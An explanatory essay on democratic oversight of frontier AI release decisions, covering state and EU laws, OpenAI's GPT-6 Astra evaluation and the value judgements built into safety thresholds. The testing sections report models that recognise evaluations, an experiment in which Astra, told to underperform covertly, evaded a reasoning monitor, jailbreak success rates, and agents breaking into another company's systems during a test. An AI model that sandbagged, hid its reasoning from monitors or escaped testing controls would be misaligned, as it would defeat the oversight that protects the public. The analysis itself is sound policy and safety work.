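# Democratic oversight of AI releases that depend on developers' own safety tests

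## Who decides whether an AI model is released

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before letting the public use them. Staff check, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company then uses the results to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions or hold it back.

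As of December 2026, the company that develops an AI model decides whether to release it. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to explain how they make this decision and to disclose some of what they find, and laws in New York and Illinois will require much the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three state laws requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model. Democratic oversight of AI releases concerns how much influence voters have over the decision through the people they elect.

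### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Officials need something they can measure, so the state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step such as one multiplication. The count includes later rounds of training that refine an existing model. California's legislators knew that this is a rough measure of ability. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they accept that models from smaller companies may one day pose serious risks too, and they require the state's Department of Technology to advise every year on whether the definition needs changing.

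The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A bank that uses OpenAI's model for the chat window on its website is a customer. The three state laws place their heaviest duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Giving outsiders access mainly for testing does not count. Use within the company, such as engineers writing code with an unreleased model, is called internal use, and the laws handle it separately.

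A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. A tester might check whether the model can break into a practice computer network unaided, or compare its answers to virology laboratory problems with those of trained scientists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release.

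A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer promises to add safeguards or not release the model. For example, a threshold could be that the model can guide a person with no scientific training through making a known pathogen. Safeguards make a dangerous ability harder to misuse. The model might refuse certain requests, a filter might block certain answers, or the company might give access only to customers it has vetted.

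Developers publish safety frameworks that state what they test, where their thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses one. For example, a framework might say that the developer will release a model that crosses the pathogen threshold only behind filters that outside experts have tried and failed to break. The framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a model report describes the tests, risks and safeguards for one of them. Companies often call this report a system card, and California accepts a system card as the report its law requires if it includes the required contents.

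When safety tests are inconclusive, the decision to release a model depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help. The companies could have waited for better tests, but they released the models with additional safeguards.

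The American laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model that made thousands of small frauds easier, however large the total loss.

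### From company promises to law

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, and most of the risk management they describe was still voluntary. California's legislators credited the industry with making frameworks a normal practice but found that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. New York's legislators later repeated the finding almost word for word. In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Under the state laws, each developer still writes its own framework but can now be penalized for breaking it. Under the amendments in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the attorney general can seek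 up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation of its own framework.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the history of California's and New York's frontier AI laws in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another firm, Morrison Foerster, gives the history of Illinois's law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

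- California SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to tell the state about serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which the state amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, puts similar duties under a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
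- Illinois SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, resembles the other two and is the first state law to require independent safety audits as well.
- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties.
- The Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.
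- The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, would create federal duties of the same kind and have the Commerce Department license outside organisations to judge the largest developers' safety measures.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and its text is still changing. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The July version would stop states from adding new rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).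 Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it must start again in the next House, which will have a Democratic majority.

### The chain of delegation

Voters and most legislators rely on others to examine AI models. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation: voters choose legislators, legislators give powers to an agency, the agency supervises a developer, and the developer brings in an outside person or organisation to evaluate its model. People delegate largely because others know more than they do, which also makes it hard for them to check the result.

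Voters know what companies publish and what journalists uncover. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of respondents said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But voters can't express an opinion about one model's test results by voting for a candidate.

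Legislators can know more, because they take testimony, employ staff and receive agency reports. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a yearly report that combines information on serious AI incidents without identifying the companies. The office can also choose to forward individual incident reports.

The office's staff see those incident reports in full, normally within 15 days of a developer discovering the incident. About every three months they also receive confidential summaries of any assessments by large developers of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's public records law does not cover the reports or the summaries, and the clause that lets the office forward incident reports to the Legislature does not mention the summaries. When a developer releases a new model, however, the staff see only the published model report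 that everybody else sees.

The developer's staff also know the full results, which tests they decided not to run, how close the model came to a threshold, and how well the safeguards held up when colleagues tried to break them.

An outside evaluator usually knows less than the developer, since it sees only what the developer shows it, but it adds a second judgement from someone whose pay should not depend on the release going ahead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature, lets an auditor see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying or note-taking. The developer hires this auditor and may pay it. The state gets a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor may know more about the company's safety work than the officials who supervise the company. The audit covers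 only whether the developer complied with its duties under the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company whose thresholds were far too lax could still pass.

Legislatures have a reason for delegating so much. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) divide risk management into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. They find that most AI standards for this work predate general-purpose models and that the science has no stable consensus, so legislators have no agreed threshold to write into law. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

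That is a good argument for letting experts design the tests, but a weaker one for letting developers choose how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues place that choice in the planning stage, before testing starts. Scientists can estimate the chance that a model helps a would-be poisoner. Whether the public should accept that chance in exchange for a better model is a political question, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

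### Four tests of oversight

Whether elected bodies meaningfully oversee AI releases depends on four criteria. An elected body can meet them through an agency that answers to it.

1. Can elected bodies set the standard? Requiring developers to have a standard is a smaller thing. SB 53 obliges a large developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and leaves their level to the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, goes a step further with a general rule that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but applicants for a verifier's licence would propose the methods for applying it.

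2. Can they learn the results? They need the results for a particular model, early enough to act on and in enough detail to reach a different conclusion from the company's. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a weapons test could help a person who wants the weapon. California lets developers black out material to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, and asks them to describe and justify what they remove. An elected body could still receive such material in confidence.

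3. Can they question the results? This takes the power to demand the evidence behind a summary, to put questions to the people who ran the tests, and to get a second opinion from someone the developer did not choose. Without it, legislators who read a model report have only the developer's word that the tests were hard enough.

4. Can they stop or reverse a release? Delaying a model before release and withdrawing it afterwards are different powers, and the second has a limit. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can then download and run. No order to the developer will recall those copies. A registration requirement does not meet this test on its own, either: New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the required contents are the company's names, addresses,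 owners and contacts.

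## How a test result becomes a release decision

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from a first warning to public release in four weeks. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that the model might have reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. By 1 September they had decided that it had reached Critical and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. The first customers got access two days later.

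OpenAI published documents at most stages, so outsiders can see who made each decision and how much discretion they had. The thresholds come from the April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Deciding which harms count

The process starts before testing, when staff write threat models, which describe how a person, or the model itself, could cause severe harm and what abilities that would take. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack could be catastrophic under state law and still fall below OpenAI's threshold.

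The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, approves the threat models. The company closely tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). To be tracked this way, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from the list because it did not meet these criteria, and now handles it mainly through its rules for users, though a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

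OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three scenarios that staff used for Astra's cyber abilities: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also has three biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but has shown them only to selected outside parties because the details could help someone carry them out.

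### Choosing the tests

Staff then pick tasks that stand in for parts of the harm. A model meets the High biological threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so in its four High tests the model must work out what went wrong in laboratory procedures. The Critical threshold concerns new pathogens, among other things. In one of the Critical tests, the model predicts which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly.

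For each test, staff set an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. On three of the four High tests, this is roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts. OpenAI says the thresholds for the three new Critical tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Staff also decide when to drop a test. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told that only one did. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable name that the test's designers had left in the software.

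Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI staff suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one and used that to break in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

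### Testing at full strength

A model can score badly because it refuses to answer, gets poor instructions or runs out of time. A determined attacker would work around these obstacles, so testers try to do the same, which researchers call elicitation. For several of the Critical biology tests, OpenAI ran a version of Astra without the usual refusals. For the High tests, it counted refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored.

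| High biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changed the result on the tacit knowledge test, which covers what people learn mostly by doing the work. Astra refused many of the questions, and its unadjusted score was below the threshold.

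In the cyber tests, the result depended on how long Astra had to work. Experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser, let it run up to 64 helper agents at once, and offered no ideas of their own. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that the copy they had tested lacked some of the defences in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

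The developer decides how much effort to put into testing, and that effort can fall short. In a log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought these tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. OpenAI's framework treats every result as a lower limit on what a model can do.

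### What a low score can show

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that breaks into a protected browser clearly has that ability, while a model that fails 100 times may still succeed on a later attempt.

Suppose that testers give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97^100). At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out success rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times on average.

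If every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the success rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. If each attempt took 29 hours, like the first browser attack, that would be about ten years of running time.

Small tests show even less. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. If those seven were a random sample of similar challenges, Astra's true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 35%.

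These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does so might act more cautiously than usual or deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more trials does not solve this problem, because the model could do the same in every trial.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model deliberately doing badly on tests. Staff told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. The experiment shows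 that Astra can hide poor effort when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

### Ruling on the threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile test scores in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. The group's decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so scores alone do not determine it.

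In biology, three of Astra's four scores for the High level were above the indicative thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. None of its four scores for the Critical level reached the threshold. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached even the High level, which it describes as the equivalent of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra scored 78% on real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which the company considered below its indicative threshold.

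The cyber ruling depended more on judgement. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The framework gives no number for "many". OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a browser and an operating system. Irregular saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on Irregular's finding.

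### Safeguards and repeated attempts

Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The 2025 text was stricter about Critical models, requiring staff to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

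OpenAI had not yet made the update on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test in July. It then continued with smaller training runs under tighter controls and restarted its large run on 28 August. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model needed while it was deciding whether Astra had it.

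Astra has three layers of safeguards: trained refusals, automated monitors that scan conversations, and restrictions or bans on suspicious accounts. The main threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and tried to fix them.

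An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a safeguard that rarely fails. If a safeguard fails 1 time in 20, the chance that it holds through 14 independent attempts is 0.95^14, or about 49%. An attacker who tries 14 times therefore has about an even chance of getting through at least once, and one who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance. At the 8.5% failure rate in Astra's jailbreak tests, eight tries would be enough for an even chance, although those prompts were unusually hard and the other layers would stop some of the successful ones.

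Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal but may lose their account after a few tries. OpenAI runs a stricter test, which the model passes only if it withstands every one of a set number of attempts. The company argues that someone building a biological weapon would need help with many steps, so a single answer that gets past the safeguards would matter less.

### Signing off

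The Safety Advisory Group reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees these decisions. The public gets only a summary of the safeguards report.

At this last step, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not define this as a probability or specify how sure the group must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticises this omission and concludes that the framework commits the company to little. Leaders could release or hold back the same model and claim to have followed the framework either way.

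Competition also affects the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Even so, a careless release by one company gives the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

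Astra's Critical rating led to a staged release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's programme for vetted security users got the model first, and that paying customers were to follow within days. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does sometimes hold models back, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

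### How exact the thresholds are

OpenAI's thresholds combine general descriptions with test scores that guide the decision without determining it. Other developers strike a different balance.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. This is precise but hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes its thresholds in words rather than numbers. Its first biological threshold, for example, is help for attackers with limited resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale.

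xAI, which makes the Grok models, set the most exact rule in its framework of August 2025. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests that it should refuse. An outsider with the same list of queries could check this in an afternoon. But the rule measures refusals and not what the model can do, and xAI chooses the queries. A list of blunt requests is much easier to pass than a list of cleverly disguised ones. A system that only just met the limit would also give an attacker that even chance after about 14 independent tries.

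The frameworks also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed no others. The third version, from February 2026, is a complete rewrite that relies on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of Anthropic's released models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

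### Changing the thresholds

Developers can rewrite these rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 and 2026. Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk, Fortune reported. Its new framework removed the low and medium levels and allowed it to release models rated High if they had safeguards. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no part in its decisions. Under the old rules, it could not have released Astra.

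In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into one for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In April it clarified that doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities overall and not to the productivity of researchers, who could work twice as fast without AI improving twice as fast. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

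On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier the outside evaluator METR had estimated, from internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, so the company did not need to wait for a test to confirm it. This allows safeguards to start earlier, but when a model crosses the threshold can depend on the company's own forecast, which outsiders would find harder to check than a test score.

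Many of these changes may be sensible corrections, since the tests and the models are changing too, but it is hard to tell a correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its policy, but lists version 3.0, which rewrote the policy, without one.

### How outside reviewers score the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or worked at the organisation SaferAI, published the most detailed scoring so far in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

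Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54%. This is probably the most useful number in the study, because companies already do each of these things. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

The scores have limits. The standard is demanding for a new industry, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. The scores are based on what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the study acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgement. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite and Astra's release.

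Its detailed findings match what happened with Astra. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

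## The value judgements inside a safety threshold

Setting a safety threshold means judging how many deaths would justify holding back a product that many people want. California's law starts at about 50 deaths and OpenAI's framework at thousands, and no experiment could show which is right.

Anyone who sets a safety threshold makes value judgements about which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and what benefits could justify that risk. They also decide, often without discussing it, who will suffer if they are wrong.

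### The cost of being wrong

Such choices also affect how scientists read test results, as the philosopher Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want to be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

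The same reasoning applies to tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that could succeed at a dangerous task more than 4% of the time, and a model fails all 100 attempts. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out success rates above about 3%, so the model does not need the safeguards. At 99% confidence, they can rule out only rates above about 4.5%, so the same results mean that it does. Scientists often use 95% by habit. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook whose author admitted that the usual levels had no rigid theoretical justification.

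How sure a developer should be that a model is safe also depends on whose losses count. A developer can mistakenly restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one without enough protection. Suppose the first mistake costs $100 million in delay and lost sales, and the second causes $9.9 billion in damage that extra safeguards would have prevented. The safeguards are then worth adding once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%.

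Suppose the developer expects to pay for only $900 million of the damage, because victims and taxpayers would bear the rest. If it counts only its own losses, it will wait until the chance passes 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, the company and the public would want opposite decisions on the same evidence.

Developers don't necessarily reason this narrowly. OpenAI chose the stricter reading when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks. But outsiders can't tell which losses the company counted or how sure it wanted to be, because its framework gives no figures for either. Rudner had the same complaint about the Manhattan Project, asking how sure its scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they did not demand more certainty, and whether anyone had framed the question that way.

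Some scientists reply that their job is only to report probabilities, and that others decide how to act on them. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the figure is 3%, which takes the same kind of judgement. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer succeeds. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes its conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in the argument but defends a version of the conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

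If Rudner's critics are right, testers could report the odds and leave elected officials to decide whether to accept them. If Rudner is right, testers will always make some of that decision themselves. At present the developer both tests the model and decides whether to release it, so it makes the value judgement either way.

### Harms that nobody tests for

Someone has to choose what to test before testers can weigh evidence. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) that people also exercise power when they keep a question from coming up for decision. They called this nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values and the procedures of its institutions. Scholars who study only open decisions miss this kind of power. Open decisions are attractive to study because their outcomes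 are easy to observe, according to a college textbook from SLCC Pressbooks.

Frontier safety testing covers a narrow set of harms. OpenAI closely tracks only risks that it can measure, so a harm that builds up slowly across millions of people, such as a loss of trust in the news, would be hard to include. The single-incident rule in the American laws also excludes such harms. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, losses in share value, and harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

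Legislators can argue about whether Astra's virology score is too high, but the published tests don't give them a comparable figure for how much easier the model makes ordinary fraud.

The political theorist Pamuk describes a similar case in *Politics and expertise* (2022). Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, influential disease models focused on total deaths and left out the economic and social effects of policies, including delayed treatment for other diseases and a rise in domestic violence. The scientists who chose those variables shaped how the public understood the risk and how governments responded.

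The idea of nondecisions can explain too much, since almost any gap in an agenda could be the work of powerful people. Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz did not distinguish between covert control and a general bias in how institutions work. The evidence on AI testing fits general bias better than covert control. OpenAI published its criteria and its reasons for dropping persuasion from the list. State legislators wrote the definitions of catastrophic risk into law themselves and could widen them.

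Bachrach and Baratz also warn that obedience isn't always evidence of power. If a president sends Congress only bills it will like, their passage doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, so their compliance shows little about whether the state could make them do something they opposed.

There is still a good argument for the narrow agenda. If a released model helps people commit small frauds, the company can correct it and prosecutors can pursue the fraudsters, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Blocking a release is a drastic step that makes most sense for irreversible harms. This justifies limiting the grounds for blocking a release. It is a weaker reason for limiting what developers measure, because legislators need figures on the other harms to know whether other laws are dealing with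 them.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anyone applying the definition must consider how likely and how large the benefits and the risk are. Licensed verifiers would apply it to the largest developers.

The simplest cost-benefit test for releasing a model is to multiply the loss from a catastrophe (L) by its probability (p) and compare the result with the value of the benefits (B). The model passes when p × L is less than B, so the probability must be below B/L.

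Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $80 million and the loss from a catastrophe at $10 billion. The break-even probability is 0.8%. If the verifier values the loss at $20 billion, it falls to 0.4%. An estimated probability of 0.5% then gives opposite answers, as these invented figures show:

| Value of benefits | Value of loss | Break-even probability | Result if the estimate is 0.5% |
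|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $10 billion | 0.8% | Acceptable |
| $80 million | $20 billion | 0.4% | Not acceptable |
| $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% | Acceptable |

The difference between the first two rows could come entirely from a value judgement, because the bill sets no value for a life. Two verifiers could agree on how likely an attack is and that it would kill 1,000 people, but one who values each death at $10 million would get a loss of $10 billion, and one who uses $20 million would get $20 billion.

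The third row shows that the definition has no upper limit on risk. A sufficiently valuable model could pass with a 50% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Benefits of $5 billion are plausible, since the bill requires a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. A verifier or regulator would presumably refuse to approve such a model, but would need grounds other than this arithmetic.

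The benefits are even harder to pin down than the losses. The definition covers all of a model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so a verifier could count the time a model saves office workers and leave out the small frauds it makes easier. The bill also doesn't specify what to compare a release with. If the $80 million in benefits is spread evenly over one year, and a three-month delay would let the developer remove the risk, releasing now gains only $20 million over waiting. The break-even probability for a $10 billion loss then falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. A model could therefore pass when the alternative is never releasing it but fail when the alternative is a three-month delay.

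Verifiers would judge each developer's models against this definition, but small risks add up across releases. If ten models each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. A public that accepts a 0.5% risk once might not accept a 5% risk, even for ten times the total benefit.

The probability is also uncertain, and witnesses have told legislators that nobody can measure such figures precisely. If the estimate is "somewhere between 0.1% and 1%", the result depends on which part of the range the verifier uses. Choosing a figure again raises Rudner's question of how bad it would be to guess too low.

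Congress has reasons to write a flexible rule. A fixed limit on probability would not account for a model's potential benefits, such as helping to cure diseases, and the right figure might change as models and safeguards improve. The rule at least makes explicit that a release involves a trade-off. But under the July text, Congress would choose only the form of the comparison. A Commerce Department official would decide whether the verifiers' proposed methods were adequate. Unless that official set standard values in regulations, two verifiers could value the same lives differently and both follow the law.

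### Should experts decide?

One argument for leaving these choices to experts is that ordinary people don't know enough. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that nobody has time to form a worthwhile opinion on every public question, and favoured government by trained specialists. A voter who wanted to challenge Astra's Critical rating would have to know what counts as a hardened target and what Irregular's 226 challenges involved.

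Experts can also act faster than legislatures, which rarely pass anything in the four weeks OpenAI took to assess and release Astra. A third reason is that a public debate about OpenAI's biological scenarios could help an attacker.

The political scientist Robert Dahl spent decades on the same problem with nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay, excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic energy policy. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile, Dahl (1985) examined guardianship, or rule by a small group of people who know more than everyone else and can be trusted to seek the public good. He traced the idea to Plato and Confucius and took it seriously, noting that both guardianship and democracy look bad if people judge them by their worst examples.

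Dahl argued that nuclear strategy depends on moral questions as well as technical ones. The moral questions include whether it is permissible to risk a nuclear war to prevent one, and which targets are acceptable. Even judging whether a risk is worth taking depends on how a person values the possible outcomes, how likely they think each one is, and whether they care more about getting the best result or avoiding the worst. Nuclear experts know more about missiles than other people do, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were better at moral judgement. He suspected that their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

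The attitude to risk he describes would change the FRONTIER Act calculation. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome could reject the pass in the first row of the table without disputing any of the numbers.

Guardians need virtue as well as knowledge, and this makes the case for guardianship weaker for AI developers than for the officials who planned nuclear strategy. Those officials worked for a government that voters could remove, and they didn't earn more if they accepted more risk, whereas developers make money from releases.

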